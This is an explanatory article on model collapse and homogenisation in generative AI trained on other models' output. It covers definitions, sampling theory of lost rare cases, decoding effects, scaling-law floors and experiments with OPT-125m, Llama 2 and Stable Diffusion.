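# Model collapse and homogenisation: what happens when AI models learn from the output of other AI models

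## What it means to train a model on other models' output

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models such as GPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion are generative models. Early generative models learned almost entirely from material made by people, but later ones increasingly learn from material that includes the output of earlier models. Researchers have studied two possible results. Model collapse is a loss of rare cases, variety or accuracy that builds up as each model in a series trains on its predecessors' output. Homogenisation is a growing similarity between the outputs, or the errors, of different models.

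The term "model collapse" comes from a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023). *Nature* published a revised version in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The name echoes "mode collapse", an older fault in which a single image generator keeps producing a few kinds of picture. According to the group's post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they first used "model dementia" but dropped it after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected.

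Both effects depend on where data come from. Real data are data that people produced or measured in the world, and synthetic data are data that a generative model produced. The terms describe only the data's origin, not their accuracy.

### A model as an estimate of a distribution

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, set out the structure that generative models share. There is an unknown distribution $p_{data}(x)$, which assigns a probability to every possible item $x$: a sentence, a picture, a patient record. Developers have only a finite sample from it, the training set. They fit a distribution $p_\theta(x)$ to that sample, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and aim for $p_\theta \approx p_{data}$. Anyone who then uses the model draws new samples from $p_\theta$. A language model does this piece by piece, because it factors the probability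 of a whole text into the probability of each next word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) given the words before it:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each text a model generates is a sample from the model's estimate of the distribution of text. This does little harm when the text is used once, but if another developer trains a model on many such texts, the second model estimates the first model's distribution, including its mistakes, and adds its own sampling error.

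The tail of a distribution is most exposed to this. It consists of rare cases, which each have a low probability but together often make up a large share. Imagine an archive of patient records in which 2,000 rare diseases each account for one record in 20,000. Together they make up a tenth of the archive. A random training set of 20,000 records will contain one case of each disease on average, but more than 700 of the diseases will, by chance, not appear at all. A model that fits this set closely will hardly ever generate the missing diseases, so a second model trained only on the first one's output will have few or no examples of them to learn from.

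Researchers usually judge the quality of the fit by test loss, a model's average error on real data held back from training, so lower is better. For language models they often convert it into perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. An average can hide worse performance in the tail, though. In the imaginary archive, a model could get worse on the rare tenth of the records and a little better on the rest without changing the average. For that reason, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish population risk, the expected loss over the whole real distribution, from tail risk, the expected loss on its rare cases alone.

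### How model output gets into training data

Developers train a large language model in stages, and the output of other models can enter at any of them. They first pre-train a base model on a very large body of text, and make other models from it by further training. Post-training on worked examples, human preferences or rewards then shapes how the model answers. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published accounts of well-known models and added a later stage, the update, in which developers reuse part of their old data and collect more from the web.

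Some machine-written text enters training data by accident, because crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk, collect it along with everything else. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its base model on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It still found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and says its own model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from them. The paper gives no count, so the case shows that model output can enter training data this way but gives little indication of how much does.

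Developers also make synthetic data on purpose. Vu and colleagues cite Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. Its training data included synthetic "textbooks", and its post-training data included synthetic material meant to fill gaps in mathematical reasoning. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) puts the synthetic share of data above 98% in the documented cases of alignment training, the part of post-training that fits a model to human wishes. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic training recipe for language models.

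Purpose-made data differ from stray web text because somebody can choose what to keep. The program, person or other model that makes this choice is called a verifier. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, compare mathematical answers with known results and run generated code against test cases. Samples that pass such a check are no longer a random draw from the model, so a result about unfiltered output may not hold for them.

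Distillation is one kind of purpose-made data. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, usually because the student is smaller and cheaper to run. DeepSeek distilled several smaller models from R1. One round of distillation produces a copy of the teacher, perhaps an imperfect one, but the worry about collapse is about many rounds, where each model is trained on the output of the one before.

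To study many rounds, researchers number them. A generation is one round of training a model and sampling from it, and generation 0 trains on real data only. Everything after that depends on how the next training set comes together. Suppose generation 0 trains on 1,000 real items and every model then generates 1,000 more:

- Under "replace", generation 3 trains on the 1,000 items from generation 2 and on nothing else.
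- Under "mix", a set share of real data goes in every time, say 100 real items and 900 from generation 2.
- Under "accumulate", nothing is thrown away, so generation 3 trains on 4,000 items, a quarter of them real.

The early alarming results assumed that each model's output replaces the data used to train earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody deletes existing internet data after training a model. Vu and colleagues looked at successive versions of Llama, GPT and Phi, and think practice is closest to accumulating data and then training on a subsample of it. They have less evidence for the period after 2023, when developers largely stopped publishing what they train on.

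### Narrowing along a chain, similarity across models

Model collapse narrows a model's output compared with that of its ancestors, while homogenisation makes models that exist at the same time more similar to each other. Either can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both reduce variety.

Gilestro compares the narrowing of a chain to how rare surnames vanish from a small village even though nothing selects against them. Two isolated villages will each end up with few surnames, but there is no reason to expect the same few. In the *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues consider an extreme version of this, a closed chain over a finite list of items in which every model copies the frequencies in its sample exactly. Such a chain must end with all its probability on one item, and the chance of ending on a particular item equals that item's probability in the original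 data.

If two separate chains start from the same four words, each with probability 1/4, each chain eventually produces only one word. The two chains end on the same word one time in four, which is also how often two random draws from the original data would match. So although each chain loses all its variety, the outputs of the two chains, averaged over many pairs, are no more alike than they were at the start. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a related process for models with continuous parameters, in which each round of retraining moves the estimate by a random step, so separate chains follow separate random walks.

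Conversely, models can give similar answers without having narrowed or trained on synthetic data. Two models trained by different developers on the same web crawl will give much the same range of answers if both reproduce it faithfully, including its rare cases. Real training sets do overlap. Vu and colleagues found that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models had all drawn on parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

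The two effects can move in opposite directions, with a model's range widening while the differences between models shrink. When Vu and colleagues trained language models on each other's output, a model could pick up concepts missing from its original data, while the models' performance on shared tasks became more similar.

A common way to measure how similar texts are is to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Embedding similarity is the closeness of two lists, usually measured as the cosine of the angle between them. The score means little without a baseline, which is the score expected without the claimed effect, because texts can be similar for other reasons, as when two strangers both correctly name the capital of France.

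### Eight definitions of model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues described two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. The preprint's definition of late collapse also includes the entangling of different modes (the clusters of typical cases in a distribution), but the *Nature* version leaves this out.

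Other researchers adopted the term "model collapse" but gave it different meanings. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, often unstated and sometimes several in one paper. They sort these definitions into three families, which concern test loss over the generations, the shape of the distribution, and the value of additional data. Researchers describe the value of additional data with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how test loss falls as data, model size or computing power grows.

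An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a team retrains a model of patient records for ten generations, with some real records in every training set. Test loss rises from 2.00 to 2.20 by the fourth generation and stays there. A large sample of output from generation 0 contains 1,900 of the 2,000 rare diseases, but a sample of the same size from generation 10 contains only 1,200. The common diseases keep their frequencies and stay distinct, and no medically impossible records appear.

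| Family | Model collapse occurs when ... | In the invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | test loss rises catastrophically, meaning fast and far | No, though papers often leave the threshold undefined |
| Test loss | test loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Yes |
| Test loss | test loss grows without limit over the generations | No, as far as ten generations can show |
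| Deformed distribution | variance shrinks towards zero | No |
| Deformed distribution | whole modes vanish or blur into each other | No |
| Deformed distribution | the tail of the real data disappears | Yes, in good part |
| Deformed distribution | models produce items that the real distribution does not contain | No |
| Weaker returns from data | the scaling law changes | Unknown without runs on several amounts of data |

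(Schaeffer and colleagues list the changed scaling law under the second family as well as the third.)

Researchers can agree on every number in an experiment and still disagree about whether it shows collapse. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained a generator of face images on a growing mixture of real and synthetic pictures. The distance between its output and real images, on a standard measure, doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse, in effect because the error had risen. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

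The meaning of collapse can also shift within a single paper. The 2023 preprint defines collapse by lost tails and entangled modes, but one of its main mathematical results is that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples moves ever further from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues analyse that growing distance and find that lost tails do not cause it. The curve does become narrower, but the distance grows without limit because the curve's centre drifts. A reader who applied the opening definition to the theorem would mistake the cause of the growing distance, and might then try the wrong remedy.

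Schaeffer and colleagues are not neutral, since Schaeffer co-wrote the 2024 paper that interpreted the face-image curve as stability. When a paper doesn't state its definition, deciding which one it uses also takes judgement, and they accept that others may dispute their annotations. Their main finding still seems safe, because researchers still use the term differently. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, study among other things how many generations pass before a chain forgets a given word. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a shift from generalising to memorising in image models, which is hard to fit into any of the eight definitions. Xie and Hu hold that collapse always involves worse performance, while *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) calls it "not a monolith but rather a spectrum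 of pathological behaviors".

A claim that collapse is inevitable, or that it is easily avoided, can be checked only if we know which kind of collapse it refers to (loss of the distribution's tails, loss of variance, or higher test loss) and what happened to the real data between generations.

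## How repeated sampling loses rare cases

The loss is easiest to derive for a "replace" chain, in which each model trains only on its immediate predecessor's output. Shumailov and colleagues assume such a chain in the mathematics of their *Nature* article. A misprint in the original version set the share of new model output to zero, which would have removed the effect under study. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) restored the intended condition. Keeping real data in the training set slows or stops much of the loss described below, so the rates given here describe an unfavourable case.

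### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three errors that compound over the generations. They consider the primary one to be statistical approximation error, which arises because every training set is finite and can miss rare cases. This error would disappear if samples were unlimited.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution, however much data it has. Suppose the real data form two humps and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit peaks between the humps, where real data are scarce. Without the other two errors, this error occurs only once, because the next model can match the first model's bell curve perfectly.

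Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training may produce a poor fit because the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters is biased or because developers chose an unsuitable objective.

The errors interact, so a more flexible model is not always safer. It can fit the real distribution more closely, but it can also fit chance patterns in its sample. If it then gives high probability to something very rare in the real data, the next generation will train on many examples of it.

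### Counting the missing cases

This example isolates the effect of finite samples by using a model that copies the frequencies in its training set exactly. The real distribution has 1,000 cases, each with probability $q = 1/1000$, and every training set contains $M = 1000$ random draws. A round consists of drawing a training set and fitting a model to it, with the first training set drawn from real data.

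A single draw misses a given case with probability $1-q$. All $M$ draws miss it with probability

$$(1-q)^M = 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

so about 37% of the cases are gone after one round. The *Nature* article prints $1-q$ as the probability of "sampling no data at some generation", and a reader could easily take that for the chance of loss in a single round. It is correct only as the chance that the case disappears sooner or later in an endless chain. Suresh and colleagues derive the same value for a chain with two outcomes.

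In the second round, the surviving cases no longer have equal chances. About 37% of the original cases turned up once in the first training set, 18% twice and 8% more often. A case that turned up once still has probability 1/1000, so it again has a 37% chance of being absent. For a case that turned up twice, the chance is about 14%. Including the cases lost in the first round, 53% of the original cases are gone after the second round and 63% after the third.

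Suresh and colleagues give a formula for any number of rounds $k$:

$$P(\text{case gone after } k \text{ rounds}) \approx e^{-Mq\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1,\quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

The sequence $g_k$ starts at 1, 0.632 and 0.469, and always lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the chance of loss, but it is nearly exact for rare cases. This bound depends on the sample size and the probability only through their product $Mq$, the expected number of copies of the case in a training set. Each rare disease in the imaginary archive of patient records also has one expected copy, so the chance of loss is the same. About 1,060 of the 2,000 diseases are missing after two rounds and about 1,250 after three.

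Cases that occur more often in the original data tend to last longer, roughly in proportion to their count. A case that occurs 100 times has an even chance of surviving about 290 further rounds. Suresh and colleagues compared their bounds with simple language models that only count short sequences of words. They started from a collection of Wikipedia articles and generated a million words per generation. The bounds closely tracked the number of surviving items, even for sequences of several words, although the proof covers only single words.

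Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, reach a similar formula by treating each probability as a quantity that changes at random until it reaches zero. Their formula for the chance of loss by round $k$ is $e^{-2Mq/k}$. For a case with one expected copy in the first round ($Mq = 1$), it gives 14% after that round, when the correct figure is 37%. By the tenth round it gives 82%, close to the 84% from the formula of Suresh and colleagues. It is useful because it leads to a simple expression for the time until the first of many cases disappears. In simulations with 100 cases and a million draws per round, the first case disappeared after 45.6 rounds on average, against a predicted 46.4.

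Benati's team also trained a small neural network to predict sequences of 30 possible states, then repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples each time. Over 100 runs, the network first lost a state after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the theory. The team concludes that, in this setting, sampling noise matters far more than the model's architecture.

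Gilestro found larger departures from perfect copying. Two small networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the theory predicts, though they also preserved spurious items. An image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and regenerates them, lost variety faster. It concentrated on its most common kinds of picture and went from thirty kinds to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable setting to the copying step. Sampling theory therefore gives a useful reference rate, but a real learner can lose variety faster or more slowly. Benati's network probably matched the theory so well because training on 100,000 examples of a 30-state task leaves little error beyond that caused by sampling.

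### Why total collapse takes so long

Rare cases disappear within a few rounds, but variety as a whole declines very slowly. One measure of variety is the chance that two random draws from a model differ. Each draw in effect copies a random item from the model's training set of $M$ items. With probability $1/M$, both draws copy the same item and are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate items, which differ as often as two draws from the previous model. On average, the chance of a difference is therefore multiplied by $1 - 1/M$ each round. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simple next-word model in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*.

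In the example with 1,000 equally likely cases, the two measures come apart at once:

| Rounds | Cases gone | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 53% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 63% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 84% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 98% | 90.4% |

The second measure takes nearly 700 rounds to halve. Two draws will almost always differ whether 1,000 or 400 distinct cases remain. An experimenter who tracked only this kind of measure would see almost no change while most of the cases disappeared.

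The process ends in what Seddik and colleagues call total collapse, when a single case has all the probability. They prove that this takes at least order $M$ and at most order $M^2$ rounds on average, and their simulations suggest that it takes close to $M$. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate more specifically that the waiting time is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and for $N$ equally likely cases it is $\log N$.

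The entropy rule is right for two cases, but it appears to overstate the time when there are many. Baxter, Blythe and McKane, in *Exact Solution of the Multi-Allelic Diffusion Model*, solved the corresponding problem for genetic variants in a population of fixed size. In the terms used here, their theory gives an expected time of

$$-2M\sum_i (1-p_i)\ln(1-p_i)$$

rounds, where $p_i$ is the starting probability of case $i$. With two cases this equals twice the sample size times the entropy. With more it never exceeds about $2M$, however many cases there are. The reason becomes clear if we trace the items of the latest training set back through the chain. Each was copied from an item one round earlier, and any two lines of descent have a one in $M$ chance of meeting in each round. After about $2M$ rounds, on average, all the lines have met in a single ancestor, so every item is a copy of it.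 For the 1,000 cases the expected time is about 2,000 rounds. The entropy rule would put the time at several thousand and let it grow without limit as the number of cases rises.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude from their estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing even the onset of collapse, because the stock of public text is around a quadrillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Even with the lower ceiling of $2M$, total collapse would still take an enormous number of generations. But the time to total collapse is a poor guide to when collapse begins. A fact that occurs once in the quadrillion tokens has the same 37% risk of being lost in the first resampling as a case that occurs once in a sample of a thousand.

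A language model learns a separate distribution of next words for each context, rather than one distribution for all text, and Seddik and colleagues point out that the number of samples per context can be small. If a phrase occurs 50 times in each training set, then on the same theory the chain would settle on a single continuation for it within about 100 generations, on average, however large the rest of the training set was. Real networks share what they learn between similar contexts, which the theory doesn't allow for, so 100 is a rough indication at best.

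### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

For quantities that vary continuously, unlike the separate items of language, Shumailov and colleagues analyse a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Its two parameters are the mean $\mu$, which locates its centre, and the variance $\sigma^2$, which measures its width. In each round, we draw $M$ numbers from the current curve and use their mean and variance as the parameters of the next curve.

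Their theorem shows that, as the rounds continue, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 and the expected squared distance between the current curve and the original grows without limit. These results describe different things, and combining them can easily give a wrong picture of a typical chain.

The variance part can look paradoxical, because the usual estimate of variance is unbiased. If the current variance is $\sigma_t^2$, the next one is

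$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2 F_t$$

where $F_t$ is a random factor with an average of exactly 1. The expected variance therefore stays at its original value for ever. Yet the variance in almost every run goes to zero, because the factors multiply.

As a simplified example, suppose each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 times the original variance. Their average is 1, but three of the four are below 1. After 100 rounds, a run with 50 increases and 50 decreases has $0.75^{50}$ times the original variance, which is less than a millionth. The average is still 1 only because a tiny number of runs have enormous variance.

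For the Gaussian the random factor stays closer to 1 when the samples are larger, and the decline is correspondingly slow. With $M = 100$ the typical variance halves about every 68 rounds. Suresh and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that the standard deviation $\sigma_t$ still exceeds a small value $\varepsilon$ after $t$ rounds:

$$P(\sigma_t > \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma_0}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-t/(4M-1)}$$

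With 100 samples per round, this bound guarantees that after about 2,100 rounds at most one run in twenty has a standard deviation above a tenth of the original. The bound is loose, and most runs fall below that level much sooner. The number of rounds the bound requires grows in proportion to the sample size, as in the discrete case.

The mean moves as well. The average of $M$ draws differs from the true centre by a random amount with variance $\sigma_t^2/M$, and the next curve is centred on the mistaken value. In the random walk that *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes, the sample size in each round controls the length of the step. Since the expected variance never falls, the expected squared displacement of the centre grows steadily:

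$$E\left[(\mu_t - \mu_0)^2\right] = \frac{t\,\sigma_0^2}{M}$$

This is the growth behind the second part of the theorem. The distance in question, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn one curve into another. For two bell curves its square is

$$(\mu_t - \mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_t - \sigma_0)^2$$

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the divergence to the first term, the drift. They also state that the second term, for the width, goes to zero, which appears to be a mistake. As $\sigma_t$ goes to zero, the second term goes to $\sigma_0^2$, because the new curve has lost all the width of the old one. The term's expected value tends to $2\sigma_0^2$, because rare runs with huge variance add another $\sigma_0^2$. In both cases the term stays bounded, so it cannot make the distance grow forever.

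A single run is much tamer than the theorem first suggests. The size of each step in the mean depends on the curve's current width, so the steps shrink as the curve narrows, and the mean settles. Suresh and colleagues prove that this happens in every run, apart from exceptions with probability zero. They also plotted 25 chains that started from the same curve, with 100 samples per round. In all of them the width moved towards zero, while the means moved towards different values.

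The typical variance falls by a factor of about 2.7 every $M$ rounds, so the squared steps of the mean add up to the order of $\sigma_0^2$, and the mean typically moves by about one original standard deviation. In an ordinary run, the lost width adds about as much to the squared distance from the original as this drift does. The *Nature* article's summary, that the approximation moves arbitrarily far from the original, is true of the average over all possible runs but of almost no individual run.

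### Decoding rules that remove the tail

All these derivations assume that a model's output is a random draw from the distribution it has learned. This is often untrue of language models. A decoding rule turns the model's probabilities into text, and developers usually prefer rules that favour likely words, because purely random draws produce more nonsense.

Beam search generates text by extending several candidates at once, keeping the most probable ones at every step and returning the best at the end. Top-p sampling draws each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen share $p$. Temperature $\tau$ changes the relative odds of all the words by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely.

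Suppose a model gives four possible next words the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With top-p sampling at 0.9, only the first two can appear, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Another model trained on this output will have no examples of the last two words in that context, however much of the output it trains on. With a temperature of 0.5 instead, all four words remain possible, but the probability of the rarest falls from 2% to about 0.1%.

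Finite sampling leaves each case's expected probability unchanged, but a rare case can disappear by chance, and once its probability reaches zero it cannot return. Decoding at a temperature below 1 shifts probability from rare words to common ones in every generation, and larger samples cannot slow this loss. Ten generations at a temperature of 0.9, a mild setting, raise the ratio between two words' probabilities to the power $1/0.9^{10}$, or nearly 2.9. Even with unlimited samples and perfect learning, a word that started with a tenth of the most common word's probability would end with about 1/740 of it.

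Shumailov and colleagues generated the text for their language-model experiment with five-way beam search, so their results combine the effects of decoding and finite sampling. The article's mathematics covers only finite sampling.

### A floor under test loss

Losing the tail also changes what a developer gains by collecting more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, work this out for data that follow a power law, in which the case of rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Word frequencies follow roughly such a law. If $\beta = 3/2$, the hundredth most common case is a thousand times rarer than the commonest. The exponent must be greater than 1, and a larger exponent means a thinner tail. (The paper states the opposite at one point, but its formulas agree with the description here.)

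Their simplest learner only memorises. It answers a question correctly if the question occurred in its training data and fails otherwise, so its test error is the probability that a random real question is missing from that data. A training set of $T$ items contains most cases up to a rank of about $T^{1/\beta}$, because beyond that rank the expected number of copies of each case falls below one. The cases beyond any rank $r$ have a total probability of the order of $r^{-(\beta-1)}$. Substituting $r = T^{1/\beta}$ gives an ordinary scaling law, in which the error falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$.

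Now let the training items come from a generator that never produces anything beyond rank $k$. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that the error on real data becomes

$$E_{test} \asymp T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

where $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. The first term still shrinks as $T$ grows. The second is the total probability of everything that the generator cannot produce, and no amount of its output reduces it. The error stops improving once $T$ reaches about $k^{\beta}$.

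Take $\beta = 3/2$ and $k = 1000$. The first term is then $T^{-1/3}$ and the second is $1000^{-1/2}$, or about 0.032. With the constant factors set to 1, the errors are:

| Training items $T$ | Real data | Output cut off at rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 31,600 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.033 |

Between a million and a billion items, the learner on real data cuts its error to a tenth, while the learner on truncated output gains about a fifth. (Adding up the missing probabilities directly, without setting constants to 1, puts the floor at 2.4%.)

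The cut-off need not be deliberate. A generator that trained on $T_0$ real items has itself met cases only up to a rank of about $T_0^{1/\beta}$, and its output stops there. Substituting this for $k$ gives an error of the order of

$$T^{-c} + T_0^{-c}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{1}{\beta}$$

In the example, a generator needs about 31,600 real items to reach rank 1,000. A student trained on the generator's output stops improving soon after it has drawn more items than the generator learned from.

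For a chain of $n$ generators, the paper adds one such term per generation, so the floor rises in proportion to $n$. This looks too pessimistic for plain resampling. If we apply the loss probabilities of Suresh and colleagues to the same power law, the total probability of the missing cases grows only as about $n^{c}$. With $\beta = 3/2$, eight rounds would raise the floor by about 70%, compared with eightfold under the paper's formula. The growth is slower because later rounds remove many of the same kinds of case that were already at risk in the first round, and the cases that survive have more copies.

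Low temperature makes the error fall more slowly but doesn't stop it at a floor, because it thins the tail without cutting it off. For the same power law, a temperature of 0.9 changes the error from $T^{-1/3}$ to $T^{-0.3}$, so a learner would need about 4.6 million synthetic items to match a million real ones. Here too the paper's text reverses the direction, associating thinner tails with smaller exponents and temperatures above 1.

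Unlike a learner that only memorises, a language model can often answer questions it has never seen. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore extend the theory to a model that predicts a probability for each next word and to one with limited memory. A similar floor remains in both. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. This is a convenient test because large divisors are rare and their frequencies follow a power law. A network trained on clean data learned new divisors in bursts. When a network was trained on data generated by an earlier one, its progress tapered off, and it never learned some of the divisors that the network trained on clean data had learned.

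The test closest to practice used Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia, had it generate new endings for the passages, and fine-tuned the next model on those endings. Adding more data from the first generated set helped less than adding real data, and adding data from the second set helped much less than that. This is the loss of scaling that the theory predicts. The experiment can't separate the causes of the loss, because the team used top-p sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9 together. The test was also milder in one respect than having the model write whole passages, because the first three-quarters of every passage was real text.

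## What happens when models are retrained on their own output

The theory of repeated sampling describes ideal learners, so researchers have also retrained real networks on their own output. The best-known test is the language-model experiment in the *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues. They used Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the Llama 2 model that Dohmatob's team retrained.

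### The OPT-125m experiment

The team first fine-tuned OPT-125m on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block as a prompt, and had it write the next 64 tokens with five-way beam search. The next model trained on these continuations, which formed a data set as large as the original. A perfect model would have reproduced wikitext2. The prompts came from the original articles in every generation, so real text still influenced the output even when the models no longer trained on it.

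The team tried two settings and ran each five times with different random seeds. In the first, every model trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and no real text stayed in the training set. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. In the second, every model trained for ten epochs and each new training set included a random 10% of the original data, and the team found only minor degradation. Because the number of epochs also changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the real text.

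The rise from 20 to 28 is a clear decline, but OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models had still learned a good deal about Wikipedia from synthetic text. (The article also gives a mean perplexity of 34 for the model fine-tuned on real text, and doesn't reconcile this with the starting value of 20.)

The team also calculated how likely the first model, which had trained on real text, would have been to produce each passage that later models wrote. Over the generations, a growing share of the passages were ones that the first model would have been very likely to produce. The later models also produced a new tail of passages that the first model would almost never have produced. These were mistakes that later models had learned from earlier ones and added to.

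One example in the article prompts each generation of the model with a passage about the masons who built medieval church towers. Generation 0 continues with revival architecture, although it dates the same church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. Generation 1 mentions a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires as well as the one in Rome. By generation 5 the output is a long list of languages, and generation 9 describes a place with some of the world's largest populations of black-, white-, blue-, red- and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. A single prompt doesn't show how common such output was.

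Language models often get stuck in repetitive lists like these, so the team tested whether repetition was causing the decline by penalising repeated phrases during generation. The models then avoided repetition by choosing worse continuations. The next models learned from those, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

### What the critics dispute

Schaeffer and colleagues object to calling this result model collapse in most senses of the term. In the preprint's version of the curve, perplexity rises at first, then falls and levels off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's value, so test loss is not growing without limit. They also see no evidence of vanished modes or lost tails. They think the results clearly meet only one of their eight definitions, in which models produce items that the real distribution does not contain.

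They are right about test loss, at least over the few generations in the experiment. The evidence is too indirect to show whether the models lost the tails of the distribution. Average perplexity could hide a loss of rare cases. The shift towards likely text looks like narrowing, but beam search would cause some of it even in a model that had lost nothing. A direct test would count how many rare words or facts survive in each generation.

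Other objections are that the model was small, that the team fine-tuned it instead of pre-training it, that beam search distorted its output, and that the harsher setting discarded all the old data. Shumailov and colleagues chose fine-tuning mainly because pre-training is expensive and because most developers adapt existing models this way. They expected fine-tuning to limit the damage, since each model stays close to the pre-trained one. They wrote that they could easily repeat the experiments with larger models and without fine-tuning, but did not.

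Later experiments used larger language models and kept adding real data, and they still showed losses. They do less to answer the other two objections, which concern fine-tuning and beam search. The newer language-model studies described below also fine-tune existing models, and the test on Llama 2 replaced beam search with other rules that favour likely words. The clearest evidence that rare cases can disappear without fine-tuning or beam search comes from much smaller models that generate images or points.

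### Early tests of variety in text and images

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text and tracked the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings in the output. Most of the measures fell over the rounds, and variety of sentence structure fell most sharply. In generated abstracts, it eventually fell below the level in human-written ones. Stories, which leave more room for invention, already showed a large gap between people and models. The researchers concluded that synthetic training data probably harm variety of form more than variety of content.

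Perplexity fell in these experiments while the models' output became less varied. Guo's team thought this might mean the models were overfitting and losing the tail of the original distribution. Someone tracking only perplexity could have mistaken this for an improvement.

The damage was easier to see in image models. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative-AI Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) repeatedly retrained Stable Diffusion on mixtures of real faces and faces it had generated. By the fifth iteration, its faces were highly distorted, whatever the proportion of generated faces in the mixture. A model retrained only on real faces continued to produce coherent pictures, so retraining alone did not cause the distortion. Selecting which generated faces to use for retraining did not slow the decline.

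The researchers then tried to repair a model trained on 25% generated faces by training it for five more iterations on real faces alone. Some of its faces improved, but others kept their artefacts. Here "collapse" means that the model produced images unlike any in the real data. The damage also showed in average scores, including the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated and real images as whole sets, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its text prompt. Neither score can show whether unusual faces deteriorated before common ones.

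### Different texts drift differently

Most early experiments used one or two data sets, so it was unclear how much their results depended on that choice. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on five collections of text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia. For each generation, they picked one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it. They used 8,000 human texts for the first generation and 4,000 texts for each later one, drawn from a pool to which they added synthetic and new human texts after each round.

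The researchers used embeddings to measure the variety of meaning in generated texts, 250 at a time, and had a larger language model rate their quality. The texts lost both quality and variety with one Reddit collection, but little of either with another Reddit collection or a set of tweets by US senators. A result from one data set may therefore not hold for another, even one from the same website.

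To find out what made the difference, the team split four of the collections into 800 clusters of texts and ran two chains on each, with different shares of synthetic data. They then used regression to relate six properties of the human texts to the losses. Varied vocabulary was the most consistent predictor of larger losses. It was associated with them in 11 of the 18 regressions, and never with significantly smaller ones. Higher-quality texts tended to suffer smaller losses, and longer texts larger ones. Texts with more varied meanings also tended to suffer smaller losses, although in the regression on all the data together this was true only for losses of quality, not of variety. These are correlations, so they do not prove that simplifying a data set's vocabulary would reduce the losses.

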